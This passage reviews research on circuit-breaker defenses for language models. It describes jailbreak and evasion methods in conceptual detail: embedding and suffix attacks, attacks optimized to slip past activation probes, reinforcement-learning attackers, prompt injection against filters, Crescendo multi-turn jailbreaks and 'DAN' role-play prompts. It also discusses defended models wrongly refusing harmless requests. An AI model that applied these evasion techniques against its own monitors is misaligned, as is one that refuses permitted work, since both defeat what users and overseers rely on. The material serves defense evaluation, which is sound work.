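The WildChat figures roughly matched those of Zou and colleagues, so neither side had simply made a mistake; the two collections measure different things. The Confirm Labs researcher read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused and found that few of the refusals had to do with danger. Claude declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, while GPT-4o wrote them. Sometimes a model had asked for clarification, and sometimes GPT-4o had labelled an ordinary answer a refusal. Claude's high refusal rate on WildChat is therefore weak evidence about whether it mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones.

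OR-Bench consists of machine-written prompts designed to provoke wrongful refusals. *OR-Bench* (2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. The RR model was the clear outlier on these prompts.

The Confirm Labs researcher suspected that RR had made the model react to alarming words instead of responding to the whole request. Adding "without breaking the law" to a harmless question often caused a refusal. The model refused to help a user who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". When a user said their neighbor was a drug dealer who liked guns, the model replied that it could not provide information on illegal activities, whereas the original Llama-3 replied with sympathy.

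*EVOREFUSE* (2025) found a similar weakness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a related model without circuit breakers. When asked for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", the model relied heavily on the words "dangerous" and "explode" and refused. It answered when the researchers replaced them with neutral words. RR may have made an existing tendency much worse. Its training data would allow this, since the harmful set is full of such words and the retain set has few harmless texts that use them.

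Another participant in the discussion pointed out that word-matching can't be the whole explanation. The RR model also refused a question about how to put one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no obviously forbidden word, and it refused harmful requests translated into French.

People also disagreed about whether the extra refusals were a fault. One reader thought it reasonable to refuse a user who asks for help installing Python "without unauthorized access" or illicit activities, because the phrasing is so odd. Few real users write like that. The Confirm Labs researcher replied that a developer must decide separately which requests the model should refuse and how hard it should be to trick the model into answering them. A defense can appear to make the model harder to trick by changing which requests it refuses. The bakery could protect its rye recipe by having its assistant ignore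 any message that mentions "rye", but then a customer with an allergy could not find out which loaves to avoid.

That reply is a convincing criticism of the headline result. Part of the fall in attack success may come from the model refusing more readily, and we can't tell from the published tests how large a part. The researcher still considered circuit breakers a major step forward in defense.

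In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that WildChat has too few difficult prompts and that some OR-Bench prompts are ambiguous enough that a developer might want the model to refuse them. They cite a request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. They recommend extending XSTest or using 1,306 similar prompts from the CoCoNot dataset. Since RR was trained on XSTest, CoCoNot would be the fairer choice here.

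The WildChat figure is probably closer to what an everyday chatbot user would experience. OR-Bench is the better guide for pharmacists, security engineers and others whose harmless work involves alarming words, even if some of its prompts are questionable. A jump from 4% to 38.5% is too large for a few ambiguous prompts to explain.

Circuit breakers also tend to produce gibberish, which Xie and colleagues consider a serious drawback wherever users need a clear and prompt refusal. Someone who asks a harmless question and gets gibberish may not realize that a safety measure caused it.

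Some of these wrongful refusals seem avoidable. *X-Boundary* (2025) trains an explicit boundary between harmful and harmless internal states, which RR lacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it tied with circuit breakers for the lowest attack success rate under ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, and its average over-refusal rate was 20.05% lower.

### Where later comparisons rank circuit breakers

The broadest later test is the 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues, which ran 13 attacks against five defenses on the same two base models that Zou and colleagues used. It reports the percentage by which each defense reduced an attack's success rate. Averaging its results over the 13 attacks gives:

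| Defense | Mistral | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard, which reads internal states and blocks the prompt | 88% | 92% |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% |
| LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens the input | 69% | 58% |
| Aligner, which rewrites the answer | 45% | 39% |
| SelfReminder, a safety instruction in the prompt | 31% | 91% |

Circuit breakers thus came second on Mistral and third on Llama-3. They needed no extra tokens or memory and had a delay of 0.21 seconds, while Hidden State Guard had a delay of 3.23 seconds and needed about 5.9 gigabytes of extra memory. Xu and colleagues observed a small drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks.

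Circuit breakers are less effective against some attacks than the averages indicate. On Llama-3, they cut the success rate of an automated attack called LLM-Adaptive from 97% to about 10%. But they cut the success rate of CodeAttacker, which disguises a request as a programming task, by only 29%, to about 41%, and that of ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, by only 24%. Zou and colleagues had tested neither of the latter two attacks and had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

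A defense's ranking depends heavily on the choice of attacks. SelfReminder, which adds a sentence to the prompt, beat circuit breakers by 14 points on Llama-3, but a similar sentence was nearly useless against altered images and forced function calls in Zou and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues excluded prefilling, one of the attacks against which RR had shown its largest gains. In their survey, they nevertheless call for testing circuit breakers and similar defenses against attackers who know how internal states are involved.

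Other comparisons leave circuit breakers out. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defenses against 19 attacks and found no single best defense. They covered only methods that screen or modify inputs and outputs, because these are the easiest to apply in practice.

Researchers who propose a new method often include circuit breakers as a baseline, though not always in the same form. *HARC* (2026) retrained them on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using harmful prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection for rerouting instead of Zou and colleagues' own set. Because RR depends heavily on its training data, results for a retrained version may not apply to the original.

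### Judges, sample sizes and attack budgets

A fixed test works well for comparing a model with and without a defense, since both versions can be given the same requests and attacks and scored by the same judge, but the judge can still favor one version. Circuit breakers are a particular problem because they produce broken text that most judges were not trained on. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge wrongly flagged answers from circuit-breaker models more often than answers from other models. In the human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges did no better on average than a coin flip on adversarial answers. The paper did not test circuit-breaker models but suggests that their gibberish could make judging even worse.

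Simko and colleagues scored the same defenses with two widely used judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT. In one of their six configurations, HarmBench's judge found an attack success rate of 54% both with circuit breakers and without them, which suggests that they had no effect. StrongREJECT's figures for that configuration were 12% with circuit breakers and 27% without, which suggests that they more than halved the danger. In another configuration, the rival method RepBend did slightly better than circuit breakers under HarmBench's judge (32% against 34%) but much worse under StrongREJECT (12% against 2%).

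*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found HarmBench's judge still competitive with newer designs, although the choice of judge changed conclusions in that study too. Zou and colleagues' manual check makes their main results more trustworthy than an automatic score would be. Beyer and colleagues recommend that everyone who proposes a defense check about 100 answers by hand and report results from at least two judges.

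Sample size is a smaller concern for the main result than for the rankings. Most safety datasets contain between 100 and 500 harmful prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. A fall from 38.1% to 3.8% is much too large to be sampling noise. But if one defense lets through 4 of 100 requests and another lets through 8, their intervals are roughly 1% to 10% and 4% to 15%, so the test doesn't show which is better. Beyer and colleagues concede that small datasets make research faster and are good enough to detect large effects.

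The technical details of a test can affect the measured success rate as much as the defense does. When Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable settings for message format, permitted tokens and numerical precision, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without a system message, it was 47%.

The number of attempts matters even more on a weak model. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Vicuna, an early open chat model, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. The success rate was 58% with five attempts, 83% with 15 and 98% with 80. A model with a low success rate on one attempt may therefore still fail against a user who keeps trying.

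Even with better judges and larger samples, a fixed test could not measure worst-case robustness. The ten conditions in Zou and colleagues' study are not independent samples of what an attacker might do. According to Beyer and colleagues, most leading automated attacks, including GCG and AutoDAN, push the model to begin its response with a set phrase, nearly always one such as "Sure, here". A defense may stop all of these attacks for the same reason and still fail against one with a different target.

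*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) draws all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and warns that developers may optimize for those attacks without making their systems more robust.

Luo and Han's results show that an aging list of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. They tried three famous prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character, such as "DAN", with five attempts per request. These succeeded at least 95% of the time on Vicuna, but at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, less often than the plain requests. A benchmark built from those prompts would have rated both newer models almost perfectly safe. Within 36 attempts, however, SeqBreak, a newer template that disguises the request, got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 98% of requests and from Claude Sonnet 4 on 60%.

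## Rerouting compared with probes that only read internal states

A model with representation rerouting (RR) has to distinguish harmful internal states from harmless ones, or it would scramble every answer. If it can do that, a developer could instead train a probe to recognize the harmful states and have the software stop the answer when the probe detects one, without changing the model. If the bakery's assistant started to give away the rye recipe, the customer would see a polite refusal instead of gibberish.

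### The implicit-classifier argument

In June 2024, shortly after the circuit-breaker paper came out, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued that people should hold off on getting excited about RR until someone had compared it with simpler methods such as probing. The only plausible explanation he could think of for how RR works was that the model learns to classify text as harmful or harmless and disrupts its own internal states when the text is harmful. RR would then contain an implicit classifier, and a probe reading the states around the same layers should be able to pick up the same information.

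For a fair comparison with RR, Roger wanted the probe to read the answer as the model writes it, because classifiers given outputs are usually stronger than those given only prompts. He also wanted the probe to score every token and act on the highest score. RR may work similarly, since a disruption at one token can spread to later tokens through attention.

Roger expected the standard attacks to make both RR and probes look better than they were. GCG and embedding attacks search for an input that makes the model comply, so they aren't designed to evade a probe. Against RR, they follow gradients through scrambled states, which makes a working input harder to find but doesn't mean that none exists. Several image defenses had looked strong for much the same reason. He suggested training a simple probe as a stand-in for RR's implicit classifier and designing the attack to evade that probe.

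He gave a 70% probability that a good probe, trained and tested on the same data, would match or beat circuit breakers within six months. He gave the same probability that no AI lab would, within a year, be using anything closer to circuit breakers than to probing and adversarial training. What developers have since published fits that prediction. He gave an 80% probability that someone would find good text-only jailbreaks for Cygnet, Gray Swan's enhanced model, within three months of an open release. A reader of *Breaking Circuit Breakers* later reported that someone had jailbroken it in three hours.

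Dan Hendrycks, one of the paper's authors, replied under the name Dan H. He wrote that the team had thought several times about building a detector but hadn't got around to it, and that it might well perform about the same. He thought that would still be a contribution, because earlier detectors had not achieved such results, and he cared more about performance than about the method. An operator could also use both. On Cygnet, he pointed out that Roger's forecast left a 20% chance that nobody would find a jailbreak in three months, and that this would be an extraordinary advance.

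They disagreed more sharply about whether this group of researchers oversold its work. Roger cited RMU, the earlier unlearning method, which was meant to remove knowledge from a model but altered only three of its 32 layers. Hendrycks answered that the paper's numbers were accurate and that he had gradually come to see RMU as more of a circuit breaker, which puts a tripwire around a concept instead of deleting it. That is close to Roger's interpretation, since a tripwire has to detect the concept.

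### Probes and rerouting on the same data

About a month later, Zou and colleagues released their code and added a comparison with probes to the paper. They trained two kinds of probe on the harmful and harmless texts they had used for RR. The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's state. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe is a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum would miss. Both read the states of the answer's tokens, at layer 16 in Mistral and at the last layer in Llama-3. If a probe flagged any token, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal.

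Because one flagged token stops an answer, the threshold has to be strict. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors were independent, it would stop about 4% of harmless 400-token answers. Zou and colleagues chose thresholds at which the models with probes refused harmless WildChat requests about as often as the models with RR.

They then ran five of their ten attack conditions, including TAP-T, which reuses jailbreak prompts developed against another model. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with the WildChat refusal rate in the first column.

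| | WildChat refusals | Direct request | Human-written jailbreaks | TAP-T | GCG | Input embedding | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 2.0 | 57.8 | 77.4 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral, linear probe | 3.6 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.0 |
| Mistral, MLP probe | 3.6 | 12.5 | 5.2 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistral, RR | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
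| Llama-3, original | 2.2 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.4 | 44.5 | 80.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3, linear probe | 6.2 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3, MLP probe | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3, RR | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

RR had the lowest average on both models. Two of the printed Mistral averages don't match the figures beside them, which average 80.4 for the original model and 17.2 for the linear probe. The ranking is the same with either set of averages.

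The probes did well for such small additions. On Llama-3, the linear probe alone stopped almost three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Mistral, the MLP probe beat RR against human-written jailbreaks and the embedding attack. About half of RR's overall lead over the MLP probe on Mistral came from direct requests, which are plainly harmful and involve no attack. This may be because Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the user's request as well as the answer, while the probes read only the answer.

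Zou and colleagues stressed that the attackers did not know about the probes or optimize against them, so this was a weaker test than the test of RR. They expected an informed attacker to defeat a probe easily, as with other filters. They thought the probes resisted these attacks largely because the probes monitored the whole answer, which is also a central idea of circuit breaking. They agreed with Hendrycks that the two defenses could work together.

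### Roger's replication

Roger spent a day running experiments with the released code and conceded that RR had outperformed the probes. He counted his 70% prediction as wrong before the six months he had allowed were up. He thought the linear probe was built sensibly. It used the best layer for each model, small weights to prevent overfitting, and the highest token score, which worked much better than the average. He found one mistake that gave the probe less training data than RR, but it barely affected the results.

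He was also wrong to expect that attacks would work much better if they could put optimized material before the request instead of only after it. In his embedding attacks on 50 prompts, the success rate against RR was 56% with the material before the request and 50% with it after, a difference of three prompts. On the undefended model, the rates were 82% and 81%.

These rates are far above the 9.6% in the paper. Roger attributed the gap to his reliance on an automatic judge, whereas Zou and colleagues had checked the judge's labels by hand. If he was right, a human reader would not consider most of the answers labeled harmful to be harmful, and a replication without the manual check would badly understate RR's effectiveness.

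Roger was also surprised that the model usually refused outright, rather than starting on a harmful answer and then breaking off as the paper describes. He called it a surprisingly strong classifier of harmful prompts and could not explain why it did better than classifiers trained for that purpose. It also generalized well to new kinds of misuse, although he tried only about a dozen prompts. In the oddest case, it refused to write an article in favor of a US military draft but would write one against it.

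The outright refusals fit the implicit-classifier interpretation but are weak evidence for it, because Llama-3 already refused most direct requests before RR and the retain set included refusals to preserve that behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) suggests what happens without existing refusals. It starts with a Mistral model that had little refusal training and a version of Llama-3 stripped of its refusals, then trains each model so that a probe stops flagging its answers as harmful.

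Models trained against a fixed probe learned to evade it and kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers fell sharply, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected models. One model, for instance, answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it introduced as a "bomb dish". Many other responses were disrupted text, which the paper likens to the output of circuit breakers. So training against an explicit classifier can produce much the same behavior as RR. This makes Roger's interpretation more plausible, though it doesn't show that RR learns such a classifier.

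Roger still thought that RR had no special advantage beyond well-chosen settings and a much better training set than earlier work. If someone tuned probes as carefully as RR had been tuned, he expected them to perform equally well. He would be surprised if training on an indirect objective generalized better than training a classifier directly. If the two performed equally well, he would choose the classifier because it is cleaner and easier to control, though he allowed that RR might be less finicky to set up.

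A later attempt to retrain RR casts some doubt on that last point. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applied RR to Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models. Training required 500 steps instead of 150, and different learning rates for different model families.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that RR might have outperformed the probes simply because it trained more parameters. For these models, a linear probe has about 4,100 parameters and the MLP probe about 264,000, while rank-16 adapters in all the layers that RR changes would have about 27 million. One could test this by attaching the same adapters, replacing the rerouting loss with a loss for classifying text as harmful or harmless, and keeping the retain loss so that the model otherwise behaves as before.

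Roger quickly tried a classifier with adapters, and it did worse than the linear probe. He suspected overfitting, because even a simple probe could separate the training examples almost perfectly, leaving little for the extra parameters to improve. But he had left out the retain loss, which might have prevented the overfitting, and had not tuned the settings much, so the proposed test has still not been done.

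*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains adapters with losses modeled on RR's, but uses their output only as a signal of harmful content and leaves the answering model's weights unchanged. A second network uses the signal to find and redact harmful passages. HiddenGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 90%. This score measures detection, so it can't show whether the design would withstand attacks better than RR.

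### What a fair comparison would need

The attacker should know about each defense and have the same budget against both. Against a probe, the attacker should look for an input that makes the model comply while keeping the probe's score low. Against RR, the attacker should target the best available stand-in for the implicit classifier, as Roger proposed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained a linear probe on the middle-layer states of Vicuna-7B, an older chat model. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the probe scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the prompts from an attack that took the probe into account, because the attack moved their scores into the range for harmless prompts. A probe could therefore match representation rerouting (RR) in a table like Zou and colleagues' and still fail against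 an attacker who knows about it.

A fair test would also match false positives on more than one collection of harmless requests. The comparison set equal false positive rates for the probes and RR on WildChat. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported that RR made Llama-3 refuse far more of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in OR-Bench. If the probes flagged far fewer of these prompts than RR refused, lowering their thresholds could catch more attacks while still blocking fewer of the prompts than RR. If the probes flagged more, RR's lead would be greater than it appears.

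Comparing probes with a classifier given only the text can show how much the internal states contribute. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) made this comparison on 15 open models, using harmful and harmless requests reworded in unfamiliar ways. Probes that read the state at the end of the request did no better than text classifiers trained on the same examples. Probes that read the state just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. However, this gain followed the model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed.

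Such a probe may give little warning when a jailbreak has made the model fully willing to answer. This finding may not apply to Zou and colleagues' probes, which read the answer while the model was writing it and so had more information. Developers have found probes useful enough to prepare them for production, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describe.

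No published study appears to have met all these conditions. The closest is *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* by Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024). They trained probes on the circuit-breaker data and designed attacks against both the probes and the RR version of Llama-3. The attacks got past both, but the study doesn't rank the two defenses at equal false-positive rates and attack budgets.

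Bailey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for Roger's interpretation. They optimized input vectors only to jailbreak the RR model, not to evade a probe. When they then trained probes on that model's states, many failed to flag the jailbreaks. They suggest that the attack evaded an "implicit harmfulness detector" inside the model and evaded the probes in the same way. Probes that read the whole answer, the kind Roger had recommended, still flagged these jailbreaks, though with lower scores. Bailey and colleagues could also evade those probes once they made that a goal of the attack.

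## Tests by attackers who adapt, and by people over many turns

Zou and colleagues' main test used standard attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. Once the models were public, other researchers could try to defeat circuit breakers, and their first results appeared in July 2024.

Such results are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same attack works on the undefended model. A 50% success rate against circuit breakers is a large improvement if the attack works 95% of the time without them, but a small one if it works 55% of the time. Some of the best-known figures don't include that comparison.

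### Attacks on the input vectors

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, suspected that the original evaluation had used a badly configured embedding attack. That evaluation reported success rates of only 9.6% on Llama-3 with representation rerouting (RR) and 15.7% on Mistral. These rates looked too low because an embedding attack can set the input vectors to any values, and in other fields attacks with that much freedom should succeed every time.

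The researchers had full access to the weights of both released models and used the original code and judge. A different optimizer and a more sensible starting point for the search raised the attack's success rate to 51.7% on Llama-3 and 57.2% on Mistral, without extra computation or tuning of the settings. When they collected 20 answers to each request during the search and counted the request as broken if the judge flagged any of them, the success rate was 100% on both models.

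Counting an attack as successful if any of 20 answers is harmful can greatly raise its success rate. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that all 20 are harmless is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The attack then succeeds 88% of the time, so even one as weak as the original could look very effective with 20 tries. But the tries may not be independent. If one request in ten always works and the other nine never do, the success rate is still 10% after 20 tries. The 100% result means that the judge found at least one harmful answer to every request. The 51.7% is a better guide to how often the attack works when only one answer counts.

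Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that, with some attacks, it takes several flagged answers to be confident of a real jailbreak. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 flagged answers by hand and found one that was not harmful, though other answers to the same request were. They also checked 20 answers that the judge had judged harmless and found three that were harmful, so on this small sample the judge was not inflating the result.

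They also conceded that the same attack succeeded 100% of the time on three models without circuit breakers (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B). They acknowledged that the attack is unrealistically strong for a company's hosted model, so it matters mainly for models whose weights anyone can download. They recommended it as a sanity check, since a defense that seems to withstand unlimited changes to the input vectors has probably been tested with a faulty attack.

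An attack that breaks every model doesn't show how much a defense helps. Easley and Farquhar tested models with and without circuit breakers, but they were promoting a rival method and had trained the circuit breakers themselves. Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of their embedding attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 93.8% to 65.6%, but made almost no difference on Gemma 2 9B (95.3% against 93.7%).

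Here too, the measured success rate depends on the judge. Simko and colleagues ran six versions of an embedding attack and counted the attack's best result for each request. Against circuit breakers, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests when scored by HarmBench's judge, but on fewer than half when scored by StrongREJECT. Against the undefended model, it succeeded on more than 90% with either judge. By StrongREJECT's measure, then, the defense still stopped many attacks that would otherwise have worked.

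### Attacks that search for text

An attacker who can only send text has a harder task. GCG, the automated suffix search, succeeded only 2.5% of the time against Llama-3 with RR in the original tests. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) measured 2% for standard GCG on 200 HarmBench requests before changing the search's objective.

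Standard GCG looks for a suffix that makes one fixed opening as likely as possible:

Standard objective: maximize P(opening | prompt)

But a model can begin with "Sure, here is" and still say nothing harmful. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, Gemma 7B had a better than 60% chance of starting with the desired words, and then completed the answer harmlessly. Their own objective considers whole answers:

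New objective: maximize the sum, over all possible answers, of P(answer | prompt) × harm(answer)

Here a judge scores the harm of each answer from 0 to 1. Suppose one suffix makes the opening 60% likely, but a harmful answer follows that opening only 5% of the time and never follows any other. The chance of a harmful answer is then 3%. Another suffix makes the opening only 10% likely but gives a 30% chance of a harmful answer overall. The standard objective favors the first suffix, while the new objective favors the second. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so the attack estimates the sum from a few samples at each step.

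The attacker had the model's weights and could add 20 tokens to each request. The success rate rose from 2% to 23% against Llama-3 with RR, and from 35% to 73% against ordinary Llama-3. The original 2% therefore looks far too low, but circuit breakers still cut the stronger attack's success rate by about two-thirds.

The abstract reports a larger rise, from 2% to 50%. The 2% covers all 200 requests, but the 50% covers only those for which the researchers had already broken ordinary Llama-3, and the attack started from the harmful answers they had obtained that way. It is therefore fairer to compare the 2% with the 23%.

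Geisler and colleagues ran one search per request and scored one answer, so repeated tries did not inflate either figure. But the same judge guided the search and scored the results, so the attack could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers saw no sign of this in a random sample of answers. They noted that the model often began to stutter late in its answers, which suggests that the circuit breaker sometimes fired after harmful text had appeared.

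Earlier results had suggested that the choice of opening mattered. In July 2024, a Confirm Labs researcher got past circuit breakers with GCG using the fourth opening they tried. Another researcher objected that this was only one request, with an opening chosen to suit it. Geisler and colleagues more systematically tested openings tailored to the model, which alone brought the standard attack's success rate to 14%.

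Circuit breakers helped more clearly against PEZ, another automated search for text, which Easley and Farquhar ran on Gemma 2 9B. They let PEZ choose 60 tokens, three times as many as GCG usually gets, and make several attempts per request. Circuit breakers cut its success rate from 57.1% to 22.2%, though they had barely affected the embedding attack on the same model. Text gives the attacker much less freedom than arbitrary vectors do, so a defense can be useful against text attacks even when it is nearly useless against embedding attacks.

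Eight of the nine original attacks had never succeeded against Cygnet, Gray Swan's enhanced model, but if the July 2024 report is right, someone jailbroke it in three hours. That jailbreak is a single case, and it can't give a success rate or show which part of Cygnet's training failed.

### A study of twelve defenses

The highest success rate for a text-only attack comes from Nasr and colleagues, who broke circuit breakers on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried. Their attacker was a language model without safety training. In each session, it sent the defended model a prompt, received the answer and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 separate sessions per request, for a total of 160 prompts. Across sessions, reinforcement learning updated the attacker's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The attack did not require the defended model's weights, but it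 did require the means to train a large model.

Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the attacks scored as successful had actually worked. They did not run the same attack on the undefended Llama-3, so their result doesn't show how much harder circuit breakers made the attack. They say they were not trying to measure this, and they gave the attacker ample computing power to test only whether the defense would hold.

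Most of the twelve defenses in the study address a different problem, prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, in order to make it act against its user's wishes. These are the results for the strongest automated attacks:

| Defense | How it works | Problem | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Adds markers or reminders to the prompt | Prompt injection | Over 95% for both |
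| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Further training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Further training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Further training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Prompt injection | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test of the input | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
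| MELON | Second run to compare actions | Prompt injection | 95% |

The attack on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defense worked and 76% when the attacker did not. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking defenses by such figures because the tests and attacks differed.

The filter results are only indirect evidence that separate classifiers are as weak as circuit breakers. Three of the four filters were small classifiers built on BERT, an older kind of language model. The attacker saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt, but an operator could keep those scores secret. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office instructions, such as a note that company policy requires deleting a file, and a filter that blocked such text would also block a good deal of ordinary mail. A request for weapon instructions is easier to recognize, at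 least before someone disguises it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which people spent thousands of hours trying to break, differ from these filters in both design and purpose.

Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, though combining several did not stop their own attacks. They also ran a contest with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who beat every challenge. On a subset where the two could be compared, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants together 100%. The contest covered prompt injection, so its results are not direct evidence about circuit breakers.

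### Were circuit breakers trained on known attacks?

Nasr and colleagues classify circuit breakers and two other defenses as training against existing attacks. They write that all three add adversarial examples to their training data, and they compare the results to early work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images failed to protect against new ones.

That description doesn't fit RR well. Zou and colleagues trained on harmful requests and answers written by an uncensored model, without jailbreaks, and for Llama-3 they deleted many of the requests. They were right to present the method as an alternative to training against particular attacks, and the comparison with early adversarial training is misleading.

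However, Zou and colleagues did use stored examples of known attacks to choose the training settings. This makes the defense depend on those attacks much less than training on them would, but it still favors settings that work against similar methods.

The grouping mistake doesn't change the 100% result, but it does change the likely explanation. Training on a fixed list of jailbreaks fails because attackers invent new ones. RR was supposed to avoid this because a model would have to pass through the same harmful states whatever the prompt. But Bailey and colleagues found that a model can produce harmful output from many different internal states. Training with RR on a fixed set of harmful answers can therefore miss some of those states, much as training on a fixed list of jailbreaks misses some prompts.

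The remedy Nasr and colleagues propose may therefore apply to circuit breakers, even though their diagnosis doesn't. They argue that adversarial training gives real protection only if it searches for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. Several later methods that train on internal states, including Simko and colleagues', already do something similar by searching for harmful states as the defense improves.

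### Harm spread over many turns

Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations, but real users can keep talking. A multi-turn jailbreak needs only ordinary chat access.

Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak that begins with innocent questions and builds on the model's own answers. At the bakery, a customer might ask about the history of rye bread, then how village bakers worked, and then what they did first. The conversation can end with the secret recipe even though no message asks for it.

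Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, ran an automated Crescendo attack on Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers. They chose ten harmful goals that both models refused when asked directly. One language model wrote the attacker's messages and another judged the results. The attacker made 20 attempts at each goal, with up to ten turns per attempt and up to ten chances to go back and rephrase.

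Crescendo succeeded 54.2% of the time against the circuit-breaker model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare this with the 3.8% average from the original single-turn tests, but the two tests used different requests, attackers and judges, so their 64.2% result for the undefended model is a better baseline. Against that baseline, circuit breakers cut Crescendo's success rate by only about 16%, compared with a 90% cut in the single-turn average. With at most 200 conversations per model, the ten-point gap is close to what chance alone could produce.

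The effect varied by goal. Success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for instructions for an incendiary device and from 68.8% to 38.5% for text promoting self-harm. It barely changed for a drug recipe, from 23.5% to 23.1%, and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for a firearm modification. Samples of 20 or fewer are too small for firm conclusions about any one goal, but the drop for the incendiary device is large enough that it is probably real.

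The automatic judge's labels did not always match the researchers' view of what counted as a jailbreak, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand, each for a different goal, and confirmed that all five worked on both models. A 2024 study from Scale AI also found that people could get past circuit breakers by hand over several turns.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the five conversations to investigate why the defense failed. They trained probes on the circuit-breaker data to distinguish harmful from harmless internal states, and the probes were over 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. Then they fed the final harmful answer from each conversation back to the model with different amounts of the preceding conversation. The answer stayed the same, so any difference in the model's internal states while processing it had to come from the context.

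The probes classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when they were given more of the conversation. In most cases, adding just one earlier turn caused the largest drop. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same material, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose sharply. In the circuit-breaker model, the internal states for a jailbroken answer mostly overlapped with those for harmless text.

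This is a serious problem for the attack-agnostic argument. Zou and colleagues had reasoned that a model's internal states while producing a harmful output would not depend on the attack used. Here the states depended on the preceding conversation, even though the output was the same word for word.

The states were almost the same when the whole conversation was presented as a single message from the user, so it made little difference who had written the earlier messages. Hiding the model's earlier answers increased the share of harmful tokens in some conversations, including the one about drugs, but had little effect in others. The harmless-looking context therefore seems to come at least as much from the user's questions as from the model's replies.

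This evidence comes from only five conversations, all using the same method. The probes were also trained only on single-turn examples, so they may have responded to some other difference between short and long conversations. Still, their readings are consistent with the model's behavior, since the circuit breakers did not activate.

The multi-turn results in Xu and colleagues' survey and in *X-Boundary* are mixed. Neither RR's training data nor its original tests focused on long conversations, and a version trained on such conversations might do better.

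### Another defense that reads internal states

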